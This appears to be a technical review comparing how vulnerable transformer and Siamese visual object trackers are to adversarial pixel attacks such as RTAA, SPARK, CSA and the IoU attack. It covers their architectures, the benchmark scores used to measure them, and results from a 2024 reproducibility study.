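# Adversarial vulnerability of transformer visual trackers compared with Siamese trackers

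## How Siamese and transformer trackers work and how attacks on them are measured

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. Someone draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the object in the first frame, and a program called a tracker must output a box around it in every later frame. The object can be anything, so a tracker cannot rely on a detector trained for cars or faces. It must also handle targets that change shape, pass behind obstacles or move among similar-looking objects. Uses include video surveillance, robot vision and driverless vehicles.

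Most recent trackers are neural networks that compare a picture of the target with part of the current frame. Siamese trackers, which date from 2016, do this by correlation, a sliding-window match. Transformer trackers, which arrived in 2021, use attention, an operation first developed for machine translation, and score higher on the standard benchmarks. Both kinds are open to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the pixels, computed so that the tracker's box leaves the target. It is less clear whether the move from correlation to attention made trackers easier or harder to fool. Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné (2024) made the comparison that comes closest to an answer in *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers*. They ran four attacks against seven trackers, though not every attack could run on every tracker.

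### One frame through the loop

*Transformer Tracking* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the tracker TransT. TransT first cuts a square around the target out of the first frame, twice as wide as the target, and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels. This crop is the template. For every new frame, it cuts out a second square, the search region, which is four times as wide as the target and centred on the target's position in the previous frame, and resizes it to 256 × 256. A convolutional network (the backbone) turns each crop into a grid of feature vectors, one for every 8 × 8 block of pixels, giving 16 × 16 vectors for the template and 32 × 32 for the search region. A fusion step then compares the two grids. A prediction head uses the fused features to output boxes, and the tracker picks one and centres the next search region on it.

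The last step is the weak point, because a running tracker has no access to the target's true position and must rely on its own prediction. If the target is 50 pixels wide, the search region is 200 pixels wide and reaches 100 pixels to either side of its centre. If an attack then pushes the predicted centre more than 125 pixels sideways, the next search region contains no pixel of a target that stayed put, so no prediction head can find it. The basic loop never searches elsewhere, so the tracker recovers only if the target happens to move back into the crop. The size of the predicted box also carries over, so if the box shrinks by half, the next search region is half as wide.

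Smaller errors also persist, because many trackers favour candidates near the centre of the crop. TransT computes its final score as

$$\text{score}_w = (1-w)\cdot\text{score} + w\cdot\text{score}_h,$$

where score is the network's own confidence in a candidate, $\text{score}_h$ is the value at that position of a bell-shaped window (close to 1 at the centre of the crop and close to 0 at its edge), and $w$ is 0.49. Now let an attack shift the box so that the true target sits at the edge of the next crop. The network may give the target 0.95 and a patch of background in the middle 0.10. The target ends up with 0.51 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48, the background with 0.05 + 0.49 = 0.54, and the background wins. On ordinary video the penalty is a sensible guard against sudden jumps. After a successful attack it defends the wrong place.

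Some trackers can carry old mistakes forward in a third way, through templates added during tracking. MixFormer, a transformer tracker, keeps the first template but adds newer ones cut from later frames. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *MixFormer* that adding these templates at fixed intervals lowered the score on the LaSOT benchmark from 68.1 to 66.6, while using a module to pick the template with the highest confidence raised it to 69.2. Bad templates therefore hurt tracking even without an attack, and the selection depends on a confidence score that an attack may distort.

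### Siamese trackers: comparison by correlation

The Siamese design takes its name from the twin use of one network: the same weights process template and search region. SiamFC, the tracker that Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016), in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*, proposed, computes

$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) * \varphi(x) + b\,\mathbb{1}.$$

Here $z$ is the template, $x$ the search region, $\varphi$ the shared convolutional network, $*$ cross-correlation, $b$ a single number and $\mathbb{1}$ a map of ones, so that every position receives the same offset $b$. Written out for one position $u$ of the result, the correlation is a plain sum of products:

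$$f(z,x)[u] = b + \sum_{v}\sum_{c}\varphi_c(z)[v]\;\varphi_c(x)[u+v],$$

with $v$ running over the cells of the template's feature grid and $c$ over the feature channels. In SiamFC the template grid has 6 × 6 cells, the search grid 22 × 22, and both have 128 channels. The small grid fits into the large one at 17 × 17 positions, and each position gets one score. The peak of this score map marks the target, and its distance from the centre of the map, times the network's stride of eight pixels, gives the displacement since the last frame.

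SiamFC finds a position but does little about the shape of the box: it tries the search region at several scales and keeps the best. SiamRPN, by Li, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *High Performance Visual Tracking With Siamese Region Proposal Network*, solved this with a component from object detection. At every position the network considers $k$ anchors, which are boxes of preset shapes, and runs the correlation twice, once to classify the anchors and once to adjust them. *Domain Adaptive SiamRPN++ for Object Tracking in the Wild* (2021) writes the two branches, for the successor model SiamRPN++, as

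$$A^{cls}_{w\times h\times 2k} = \psi_c\big([\varphi(z)]_{cls}\star[\varphi(x)]_{cls}\big),\qquad A^{reg}_{w\times h\times 4k} = \psi_r\big([\varphi(z)]_{reg}\star[\varphi(x)]_{reg}\big).$$

The brackets stand for small layers that adapt the features to each branch, $\star$ is again cross-correlation, $\psi_c$ and $\psi_r$ are the convolutional layers of the two branches, and $w \times h$ is the size of the output map. Each anchor gets two class values (target or background) and four offsets, which correct its position, width and height. For every frame, this type of tracker produces a long list of candidate boxes, each with a class score and offsets, and selects the best. DaSiamRPN, another tracker in the later comparisons, re-ranks this list to rank distractors lower, where distractors are candidates that only resemble the target.

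### TransT: two streams joined by attention

TransT keeps the shared backbone and throws out the correlation. Its fusion step rests on scaled dot-product attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are feature vectors called queries, keys and values. Queries and keys have length $d_k$. *High-Performance Transformer Tracking* (2022), the extended version of the TransT work, specifies a separate length $d_v$ for values. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well they match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps these numbers in a moderate range. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives a weighted average of the values for each query. TransT runs eight of these operations in parallel, each with $d_k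 = d_v = 32$.

Self-attention takes its queries, keys and values from the same crop and relates the parts of that crop to each other. Cross-attention takes queries from one crop and keys and values from the other, which lets information about the target reach the search region. TransT stacks four fusion layers, each of which applies self-attention to both crops and then cross-attention in both directions. A final cross-attention step fuses the result into the search region's 1,024 vectors. For each vector, the head predicts a target-or-background score and box coordinates, without using anchors. Like SiamRPN, TransT therefore outputs a list of scored boxes, so an attack that needs such a list can run on it.

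Correlation and attention respond differently to a disturbance. With the template fixed, correlation is linear in the search region's features, so a given change in those features shifts the score by the same amount whatever else the crop contains. Attention weights have a fixed total, so an increase in one patch's weight reduces the weight of every other patch, near or far. Attention could therefore dilute a disturbance or spread it, and the algebra alone does not determine which.

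### MixFormer, OSTrack and ROMTrack: one stream and one box

In a two-stream tracker the backbone processes each crop in ignorance of the other. One-stream trackers remove that separation and extract and fuse features in the same layers. MixFormer computes queries, keys and values for the template ($q_t, k_t, v_t$) and for the search region ($q_s, k_s, v_s$), joins the keys into $k_m = [k_t; k_s]$ and the values into $v_m = [v_t; v_s]$, and updates the search region by

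$$\text{Attention}_s = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_s k_m^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_m,$$

where $d$ is the key length. A single softmax now covers both crops, so every patch of the search region divides its weight between the template and its own surroundings. MixFormer repeats this through 21 blocks. (The template has a matching formula, from which Cui and colleagues cut the link to the search region to save computation.) The head is different too. It produces one probability map for the top-left corner of the box and one for the bottom-right corner, takes the mean position under each map, and so arrives directly at one box, with no window penalty.

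OSTrack, introduced in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking* (Ye, Chang and colleagues, 2022), is simpler still. It cuts both crops into patches, joins them into one sequence and feeds it to a standard Vision Transformer, dropping patches that look like background along the way. Its head computes internal maps of target scores, small position corrections and box sizes, then outputs only the box at the highest score.

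According to Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues, ROMTrack (2023) also uses a Vision Transformer but keeps two versions of the template, one processed on its own and one mixed with the search region. It also passes template features from each frame to the next, in what its designers call variation tokens. Like MixFormer, it outputs a single bounding box.

The comparisons also include discriminative trackers, such as DiMP and its probabilistic variant PrDiMP. While the video runs, these trackers learn a classifier that separates the target from its background. They then refine a box around the spot where the classifier responds most strongly.

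### What the benchmarks measure

Nearly every score in this field starts from the overlap between the predicted box $P$ and the true box $G$, also known as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}(P,G) = \frac{\text{area}(P\cap G)}{\text{area}(P\cup G)}.$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so their overlap is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67.

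GOT-10k has about 10,000 training videos and 180 test videos. Its main score, average overlap (AO), ranges from 0 to 1, though many papers print it as a percentage. It also has two success rates. SR0.5 is the share of frames with an overlap above 0.5, and SR0.75 is the share above 0.75. The box in the example counts as a success under SR0.5 and a failure under SR0.75. The official rules allow a tracker to learn only from GOT-10k's own training videos, which share no object classes with the test videos.

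UAV123 has 123 videos, averaging 915 frames each, filmed from low-flying drones. Its success score is the average success rate over many overlap thresholds, or the area under the success curve (AUC). Its precision score is the share of frames in which the predicted box's centre is within a given distance of the true centre. LaSOT, which has 280 long test videos, uses the same two types of score.

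All three benchmarks start the tracker once and let it run to the end, so an early mistake can greatly lower the score. A tracker that holds an overlap of 0.8 for the first 20 frames of a 100-frame video and then permanently loses the target scores 0.16. An attacker who causes that loss at frame 21 does not have to attack the remaining frames.

The VOT challenge, an annual competition, restarts trackers after a failure, so losing the target once does not spoil the result for the whole video. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack against Visual Object Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes the 2022 short-term protocol as follows. The organisers place anchors (starting points, not SiamRPN's preset boxes) about 50 frames apart. A tracker fails when the overlap stays below a threshold for a set number of frames. It then gets a new, correct box at the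 previous or next anchor, depending on which direction leaves the longer stretch of video. The same group's reproducibility study describes a slightly simpler version, in which the tracker always restarts at the next anchor.

VOT accuracy is the average overlap while tracking succeeds. VOT robustness is the share of the sequence that the tracker covers before it fails, and does not measure resistance to attacks. Expected average overlap (EAO), the main score, combines the two by averaging the overlap over the stretches of video up to each failure. The challenge has one version for boxes and one for masks, which mark the target pixel by pixel.

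Accuracy alone can be very misleading when a tracker is under attack. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran a black-box attack on a mask-predicting version of TransT, the tracker's box accuracy rose from 0.472 to 0.495 while its VOT robustness fell from 0.772 to 0.569. This is probably because accuracy counts only frames before a failure, so an attack that makes the tracker fail in difficult passages removes those passages from the average.

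### Clean accuracy, and what produced it

Any claim about a tracker's fragility starts from its "clean" score, meaning its score on unattacked video. The table gives published clean scores in percent. The GOT-10k column uses the official training rule. MixFormer's figures come from Cui and colleagues, and the rest come from Ye and colleagues.

| Tracker | Year | How it compares | GOT-10k AO | LaSOT AUC |
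|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 2016 | correlation | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| SiamRPN++ | 2019 | correlation | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| DiMP | 2019 | learned classifier | 61.1 | 56.9 |
| TransT | 2021 | attention, two streams | 67.1 | 64.9 |
| MixFormer-22k | 2022 | attention, one stream | 70.7 | 69.2 |
| OSTrack-384 | 2022 | attention, one stream | 73.7 | 71.1 |

TransT was the state of the art in 2021 and OSTrack in 2022, so as of 2026 their results describe designs that are four or five years old. The table does not show the clean accuracy of trackers published in 2025 and 2026.

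Training data can also change how trackers rank. TransT scores 72.3 on GOT-10k when trained on all the usual datasets and 67.1 when trained on GOT-10k alone. Its clean score in the 2024 reproducibility study is 0.723, which matches the first figure, but the study used versions of MixFormer and ROMTrack made specifically for GOT-10k. MixFormer scored 0.696. TransT therefore appears more accurate than MixFormer in that study, though it would almost certainly be less accurate under equal training rules. This matters for any test of whether accuracy and fragility go together.

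Chen and colleagues tested how much of the progress is due to attention by replacing cross-attention in TransT with correlation. AO fell from 72.3 to 62.8, and to 50.9 when they also removed self-attention. The stripped-down version also depended much more on the window penalty. Switching the penalty off lowered its score by another 12.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the full model. Merging the two streams produced a smaller gain. When Ye and colleagues rebuilt two earlier transformer trackers with OSTrack's backbone, head and image size, the rebuilt trackers scored 68.8 and 69.5, compared with 71.0 for OSTrack.

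The backbone matters about as much as any of these design choices. In another experiment in the same paper, OSTrack scored 62.7 on GOT-10k with randomly initialised weights and 73.6 after pre-training on images with hidden patches. Trackers that differ in fusion usually also differ in backbone and pre-training, so any of the three could explain a difference in how they behave under attack.

### Threat models and budgets

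A threat model states what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has the whole network and can compute how each pixel affects the output. The attack defines a loss $\mathcal{L}$ on something the tracker produces (its attack proxy, for instance the candidate list or the final box) and follows the gradient back to the pixels. In a typical form, each step updates the perturbation $\mathcal{P}$, the pattern added to the image, by

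$$\mathcal{P} \leftarrow \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\mathcal{P} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{I}\mathcal{L})\big).$$

Here $I$ is the search region, $\nabla_I\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its pixels, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\text{clip}_\epsilon$ limits every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Attacks usually take ten steps per frame. Attacks on video often start each frame from the previous frame's perturbation, which saves computation because neighbouring frames look alike.

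A black-box attacker has no access to the victim's gradients. The attacker can query the victim repeatedly, adding noise, checking the predicted box and keeping the noise that lowers the overlap. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes perturbations using a different tracker and applies them to the victim. White-box results come closer to the worst case. A small effect from a transfer attack is harder to interpret, since the victim may be robust or the perturbation may not suit it.

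The perturbation budget limits how much an attack may change the image. For white-box attacks on trackers it is commonly $\epsilon = 10$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 4 per cent of the range. The query-based IoU attack of 2021 instead limits the total amount of noise, to 10,000 in its original setting, and there is no simple conversion between the two limits. Attacks with the same $\epsilon$ can also distort the image by very different amounts. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues tested two white-box attacks on a TransT variant, both limited to 10 units per update, and measured the structural similarity between clean and attacked search regions. On this index, where identical images score 100 per cent, the similarity was 94.43 per cent for SPARK and 60.14 per cent for RTAA.

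An attack usually lowers a tracker's score, and the drop can be stated in absolute or relative terms. In the reproducibility study, the IoU attack reduced MixFormer's AO from 0.696 to 0.625, an absolute drop of 0.071, or 7.1 points. The study reports the relative drop, which divides this by the clean score, giving 0.071 / 0.696 = 10.2 per cent. A tracker that started at 0.40 and lost the same 7.1 points would show a relative drop of 17.8 per cent. Siamese trackers have far lower clean scores than transformer trackers, so the choice of measure can change which family looks more fragile.

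## Four attacks designed for Siamese trackers and what they need from a tracker

An attack computes its loss from a tracker output that Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues call the attack proxy, and this determines which trackers the attack can run on. Siamese trackers of the SiamRPN type have two good proxies, a classification map and a regression map, which together give the list of scored candidate boxes. An attacker with the network's weights can calculate how every pixel affects every entry in that list.

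Most of the later evidence on transformer trackers comes from four attacks published in 2020 and 2021. RTAA and SPARK need the tracker's candidate list and its gradients while the video runs. The cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) needs them only beforehand, to train a network that produces noise. The IoU attack needs only the final box.

### RTAA: false labels for every candidate

RTAA comes from Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*. It reuses the loss that trained the tracker, which adds up a classification loss $L_c$ and a box regression loss $L_r$ over $N$ candidates. The attack computes each of them twice, once with correct labels and once with false ones, and takes the difference:

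$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\{\big[L_c(I_n,p_c)-L_c(I_n,p_c^{*})\big]+\lambda\big[L_r(I_n,p_r)-L_r(I_n,p_r^{*})\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $I_n$ is the $n$-th candidate, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are its correct class and box labels, the starred versions are the false ones, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The false class label swaps target and background. The false box label shifts and rescales the correct one at random:

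$$x^{*}=x+\delta_{\text{offset}},\quad y^{*}=y+\delta_{\text{offset}},\quad w^{*}=w\cdot\delta_{\text{scale}},\quad h^{*}=h\cdot\delta_{\text{scale}}.$$

The attacker has the true box only for the first frame. In later frames, the attack takes its "correct" labels from the tracker's box in the previous frame, counting candidates that overlap it enough as the target. Once the tracker has drifted, the attack therefore pushes it away from its latest box, even if the target isn't there.

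Each step then changes the search region by

$$I_{m+1}=I_m+\alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\partial I_m}\right),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\epsilon}{M},$$

with $M$ steps per frame and $\epsilon = 10$. The next frame starts from the perturbation of this one. Jia and colleagues write that they minimise the loss, but this update adds the gradient and so increases it. The update must be the correct version. Take a candidate that really is the target and to which the tracker gives probability $p$. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, its contribution is $-\ln p + \ln(1-p)$. That is about −2.9 at $p = 0.95$ and +2.9 at $p = 0.05$, so minimising it would make the tracker more certain of the target.

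Jia and colleagues tested the attack on DaSiamRPN with OTB100, a benchmark of 100 videos that uses the same success and precision scores as LaSOT. The attack lowered AUC from 0.655 to 0.050 on OTB100 and EAO from 0.380 to 0.097 on VOT2018. Random noise of the same size lowered EAO only to 0.223. Attacking the box labels alone did more damage than attacking the class labels alone, and attacking both did the most.

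These results and later ones may not use the same perturbation budget. In the 2020 paper, the $M$ steps for one frame together add at most 10 units to a pixel. The pseudocode in the reproducibility study instead clips each update to 10 units and adds it to the already altered image. Taken literally, this pseudocode would let ten updates change a pixel by up to 100 units out of 255. That would help explain why an attack with a nominal limit of 10 left the search region only 60 per cent similar to the original.

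### SPARK: one rival that outscores the target

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *SPARK*, a paper presented at a conference in 2020, chose a narrower goal. Their untargeted attack does not try to spoil every candidate. It only has to lift one wrong candidate above the right one:

$$f(X_t+E_t,T)=y_t^{gt'}-\max_{\text{IoU}(b_t^i,\,b_t^{gt'})=0}y_t^i.$$

$X_t$ is the frame, $E_t$ the perturbation and $T$ the template. Each candidate $i$ has a score $y_t^i$ and a box $b_t^i$, and $b_t^{gt'}$ is the box that the tracker predicts on the clean frame. The loss is the score of that original box minus the best score among candidates that do not touch it. If the two scores are 0.95 and 0.10, the loss is 0.85, and the attack lowers it until it is negative. (The formula leaves out the window penalty that many trackers apply, so a candidate far from the centre may need a clear lead to win.)

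SPARK subtracts the gradient where RTAA adds it, because a successful attack makes RTAA's loss high and SPARK's low. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues connect this difference to research on separating the direction of a perturbation from its size, but the losses are enough to explain it. SPARK uses the boxes only to sort the candidates into those that touch the original box and those that do not, and the gradient flows through the scores.

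The perturbation builds up over time. In each frame SPARK adds a small increment $\epsilon_t$ to the increments it has kept, and minimises

$$f\Big(X_t+\epsilon_t+\sum_{\tau=t-L}^{t-1}\epsilon_\tau,\;T\Big)+\lambda\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{2,1},\qquad \Gamma=[\epsilon_{t-L},\dots,\epsilon_{t-1},\epsilon_t],$$

with $\lambda = 0.00001$. In its usual definition the $L_{2,1}$ norm takes the Euclidean length of each column of $\Gamma$, here one per frame, and adds up the lengths. Such a penalty favours a few substantial increments over many small ones, which keeps the perturbation sparse. Every 30 frames, the attack throws the stored increments away and starts again with ten gradient steps. The frames in between get only two steps each. On average SPARK needed 2.25 steps per frame.

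Guo and colleagues measured precision as the share of frames in which the predicted centre lay within 20 pixels of the true one. On OTB100, SPARK changed each pixel value by about one unit on average and reduced the precision of SiamRPN with an AlexNet backbone from 85.3 to 6.4 per cent, a drop of 78.9 points. The drop was 54.1 points with a MobileNetv2 backbone and 29.8 with ResNet-50. All three trackers compare template and search region by correlation, so the fusion step cannot explain this spread of nearly 50 points.

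The same paper tests SPARK without some of its inputs. As published, the attack also takes the template and the victim's previous box, which it uses to crop the search region. When Guo and colleagues withheld the template and let an object detector pick the object nearest the centre of the first frame, the AlexNet tracker still lost 71.0 points. When they withheld the victim's boxes, it lost 67.7. The candidate scores were much harder to replace. The ResNet-50 version lost only 2.0 points to perturbations computed on the AlexNet version, though the two differ mainly in the backbone.

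### CSA: gradients during training only

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, moved the gradient work out of the tracking loop. They trained a generator, a network that takes a clean crop and returns the noise to add to it. During training, a frozen copy of SiamRPN++ processes both the clean and the noisy crop. The clean heatmap (the classification map) shows where the target probability exceeds a threshold, and at those positions the training applies two losses:

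$$L_C=\frac{1}{N}\max(m_c,\;f_+-f_-),\qquad L_S=\frac{1}{N}\big[\max(m_w,R_w)+\max(m_h,R_h)\big].$$

$f_+$ and $f_-$ are the scores for target and background on the noisy crop, and $R_w$ and $R_h$ are the regression outputs for the box's width and height. The factor $1/N$ averages over the training batch. The cooling loss $L_C$ lowers the heatmap's peak at the target. The shrinking loss $L_S$ makes the box smaller, which also shrinks the next search region. The three margins $m_c$, $m_w$ and $m_h$ are all −5. Below that value a loss stops falling, so adding more noise does not reduce it further.

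The full training loss is $0.1\,L_C + L_S + 500\,L_2$, where $L_2$ measures the size of the noise. CSA therefore penalizes noise but sets no fixed limit on it like the $\epsilon$ of RTAA. Yan and colleagues trained the generators without a discriminator, the second network that a GAN learns by competing against, because the $L_2$ term already kept the noise faint. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues nevertheless describe the generators as GANs.

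Adding noise to the search region lowered the AUC of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 0.696 to 0.349, and its EAO on VOT2018 from 0.414 to 0.073. Adding noise to the template alone, which the attacker does once per video, lowered the AUC to 0.527. The trained generator takes less than 9 milliseconds per search region.

CSA therefore depends heavily on SiamRPN++ but requires only that the tracker under attack accept a crop with noise in it. However, it does less damage to trackers other than SiamRPN++. On LaSOT, the generator for search regions lowered the AUC of SiamRPN++ by 31.6 points. Applied to DaSiamRPN and DiMP without retraining, it lowered their AUC by 5.8 and 6.7 points, about a fifth as much.

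### The IoU attack: noise chosen by trial

Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, assumed that the attacker sees only the predicted boxes. The attack first runs the tracker on the clean frame and notes the box. It then tries out noise and judges each attempt by a weighted overlap:

$$S_{\text{IoU}}=\lambda\,\text{IoU}\big(B_t^{j},\,B_t^{\text{orig}}\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{IoU}\big(B_t^{j},\,B_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}\big).$$

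Here $B_t^j$ is the box for the $j$-th noisy version of frame $t$, and $B_t^{\text{orig}}$ and $B_{t-1}^{\text{orig}}$ are the boxes for the clean current and previous frames. The first term is the spatial overlap and the second is the temporal overlap. A low score means the noisy-frame box has moved away from both clean-frame boxes.

The search for good noise alternates between two moves. The attack begins by making a heavily noisy image $H$, on which the tracker does badly but which is too distorted to be of use. In the first move, it draws several random patterns $\eta$ that alter the current image $I_k$ without changing its distance from the clean image, runs the tracker on each and keeps the one with the lowest $S_{\text{IoU}}$. In the second, it takes a small step towards $H$, which adds a little noise:

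$$I_{k+1}=(I_k+\eta^{j})+\epsilon\cdot\psi(H,\,I_k+\eta^{j}),$$

where $\psi$ gives the direction towards $H$ and $\epsilon$, here a step size, sets how far to go. The attack stops when $S_{\text{IoU}}$ falls below a threshold or the noise reaches its upper limit. It then carries the noise over as the starting point for the next frame.

On VOT2018, the attack reduced the EAO of SiamRPN++ from 0.413 to 0.129. The same amount of random noise reduced it to 0.301, so much of the drop came from the choice of noise. The temporal term contributed little, since without it the attack still reduced the EAO to 0.149.

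The attack needs only a box from the tracker, but it has to query the tracker many times on variations of the same frame, about 21 times per frame for SiamRPN++ and 31 for DiMP. An attacker would therefore need a copy of the tracker or some way to hold it at one frame, which a live camera feed does not normally allow. The random start also makes the running time unpredictable. When Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues attacked ROMTrack, the attack sometimes failed to finish a single video in 48 hours, but after a restart from different noise it moved on to the next video in under two hours.

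Three of the attacks have published results for SiamRPN++ on OTB100, which allow a rough comparison of how much access to the tracker helps an attacker. In *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran an extended version of RTAA, which follows the tracker's gradients in every frame, and reduced the AUC from 0.695 to 0.038. CSA reduced it to 0.349, and the IoU attack, which uses only the tracker's output boxes, reduced it to 0.499. The three attacks also limit their noise in different ways, so the differences in AUC can't be attributed to access alone.

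### Which attacks ran on which trackers

In a 2024 study, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues classified every combination of the four attacks and seven trackers as "applicable" or "not applicable". They used each attack as published. RTAA and SPARK therefore used the gradients of the tracker under attack, while CSA used generators already trained on SiamRPN++, which made it a transfer attack. The table groups trackers with identical entries. The study lists MixFormer in its mask-predicting version, MixFormerM.

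| Attack | What the study's version needs from the victim | TransT, SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN | MixFormer, ROMTrack | DiMP, PrDiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA (white-box) | class and box outputs for each candidate, with gradients | applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| SPARK (white-box) | scores and boxes for each candidate, with gradients | applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| CSA (black-box) | a template and a search region | applicable | applicable | not applicable |
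| IoU attack (black-box) | one box per frame | applicable | applicable | applicable |

MixFormer gives a single confidence score for its whole prediction, so RTAA has no class labels to reverse and SPARK has no rival candidates to promote. DiMP and PrDiMP do classify positions but, according to the study, they predict the target's box directly and provide no regression labels for candidates.

The study rules out CSA for DiMP and PrDiMP on the ground that these trackers have no template and search region. This seems to conflict with the CSA paper, in which Yan and colleagues state that DiMP has both. DiMP lost 6.7 points on LaSOT when they added noise to its search region in every frame, so at least the search-region generator, one of CSA's two, can evidently run on DiMP.

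### Why TransT is exposed, and what "not applicable" refers to

TransT replaced correlation with attention but kept a Siamese-style head, which outputs a list of scored boxes. RTAA can therefore reverse the scores and shift the boxes, and SPARK can look for a high-scoring box that does not overlap the original one. The lack of anchors does not prevent this. In the 2024 version of RTAA, Jia and colleagues used TransT's own training losses, which are binary cross-entropy for the scores and a combination of generalised IoU and absolute coordinate error for the boxes.

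RTAA and SPARK can run on TransT because of its head. The fusion step separately determines what happens to the gradient and the noise as they pass through the network. The table groups TransT, a transformer tracker, with the two Siamese trackers, and groups DiMP and PrDiMP, which are not transformer trackers, with MixFormer and ROMTrack. The grouping therefore does not depend on whether a tracker uses attention or correlation. By the same logic, both white-box attacks in their published form could run on a one-stream transformer with a candidate list, but not on a Siamese tracker that output a single box.

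"Not applicable" means that a tracker lacks a proxy needed to evaluate a particular attack's loss, not that the tracker resists attack. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues come close to treating it as resistance when they write that MixFormerM is "not susceptible" to SPARK and RTAA with its own gradients, because it lacks the necessary proxies. An attacker can still use MixFormer's gradients with a different loss, because it computes the corners of its box as mean positions under two probability maps, so the box changes smoothly as the pixels change. ROMTrack has a convolutional head that locates the target's centre. If that head computes a map of scores internally, as OSTrack's does, a white-box attacker could read the map and apply something close to SPARK's loss, which takes its gradient from scores alone. The researchers did not try such variants. They also note that attackers could still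 make the perturbations with another network and transfer them, but they chose not to test this.

Two results give direct evidence that changing the loss is enough to adapt RTAA to a different tracker. RT-MDNet, which updates a classifier during the video, has no regression branch, so in 2020 Jia and colleagues dropped the second half of RTAA's loss. The AUC on OTB100 still fell from 0.643 to 0.131. The 2024 version of RTAA attacks DiMP, which the reproducibility study marks as not applicable, by using DiMP's own training loss. The AUC fell from 0.686 to 0.064, a relative drop of 90.7 per cent.

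The 2024 comparison therefore includes no white-box attack on MixFormer or ROMTrack. Their scores come only from CSA and the IoU attack, which both did far less damage than RTAA even to SiamRPN++. Later attacks filled part of this gap by computing their losses from a predicted mask (TrackPGD) or a single predicted box (ABBG).

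## TransT and SiamRPN under the same white-box attacks

Of the seven trackers in the 2024 comparison, only TransT, SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN output the candidate lists that RTAA and SPARK need. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran both attacks on all three, using the GOT-10k test videos. All of the study's white-box evidence on attention versus correlation therefore comes from one 2021 transformer tracker and two 2018 Siamese trackers.

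| Tracker | Attack | AO | Relative drop in AO | SR0.5 | SR0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransT | none | 0.723 | | 0.823 | 0.682 |
| TransT | SPARK | 0.137 | 81.1% | 0.085 | 0.032 |
| TransT | RTAA | 0.048 | 93.4% | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| SiamRPN | none | 0.406 | | 0.499 | 0.101 |
| SiamRPN | SPARK | 0.279 | 31.3% | 0.353 | 0.059 |
| SiamRPN | RTAA | 0.032 | 92.1% | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| DaSiamRPN | none | 0.389 | | 0.465 | 0.090 |
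| DaSiamRPN | SPARK | 0.255 | 34.4% | 0.313 | 0.053 |
| DaSiamRPN | RTAA | 0.037 | 90.5% | 0.015 | 0.001 |

Under RTAA, all three trackers fail almost completely, and the predicted box overlaps the target by more than half in fewer than 2 per cent of frames. TransT keeps the highest score but also shows the largest relative drop. This can happen because all three scores end up close to zero, so the size of each drop depends mostly on the tracker's original score. RTAA draws its false boxes at random, and the study gives a single score for each pairing of tracker and attack, so gaps of one or two points of AO are too small to rank the trackers.

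SPARK does harm TransT more than the two Siamese trackers. On clean video, TransT scores more than 30 points higher than SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN. Under SPARK, its score falls by 58.6 points to 0.137, about half the score of either Siamese tracker under the same attack. SiamRPN drops by 12.7 points and DaSiamRPN by 13.4. TransT's higher initial accuracy could account for its larger drop, but not for a final score below those of trackers that are much less accurate on clean video.

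The group's summaries of these results conflict. The paper concludes that transformer trackers lose more of their original performance, but in slides on the study, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe transformer models as generally more resistant than non-transformers to SPARK and RTAA. The paper's conclusion fits the table better. TransT, the only transformer tracker tested against those two attacks on GOT-10k, roughly tied with the Siamese trackers under one and did far worse under the other.

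### TransT-SEG on VOT2022

The group also attacked TransT-SEG, a version of TransT with an added branch that predicts masks, under the VOT2022 short-term protocol.

| Output | Attack | EAO | VOT accuracy | VOT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | none | 0.299 | 0.472 | 0.772 |
| Box | RTAA | 0.058 | 0.431 | 0.157 |
| Box | SPARK | 0.012 | 0.244 | 0.051 |
| Mask | none | 0.500 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
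| Mask | RTAA | 0.067 | 0.533 | 0.146 |
| Mask | SPARK | 0.011 | 0.266 | 0.042 |

(One entry in the original table contains an error. It gives the drop in box EAO under RTAA as 83.28 per cent, but a fall from 0.299 to 0.058 is 80.6 per cent. An attacked score of 0.050 would fit the printed percentage.)

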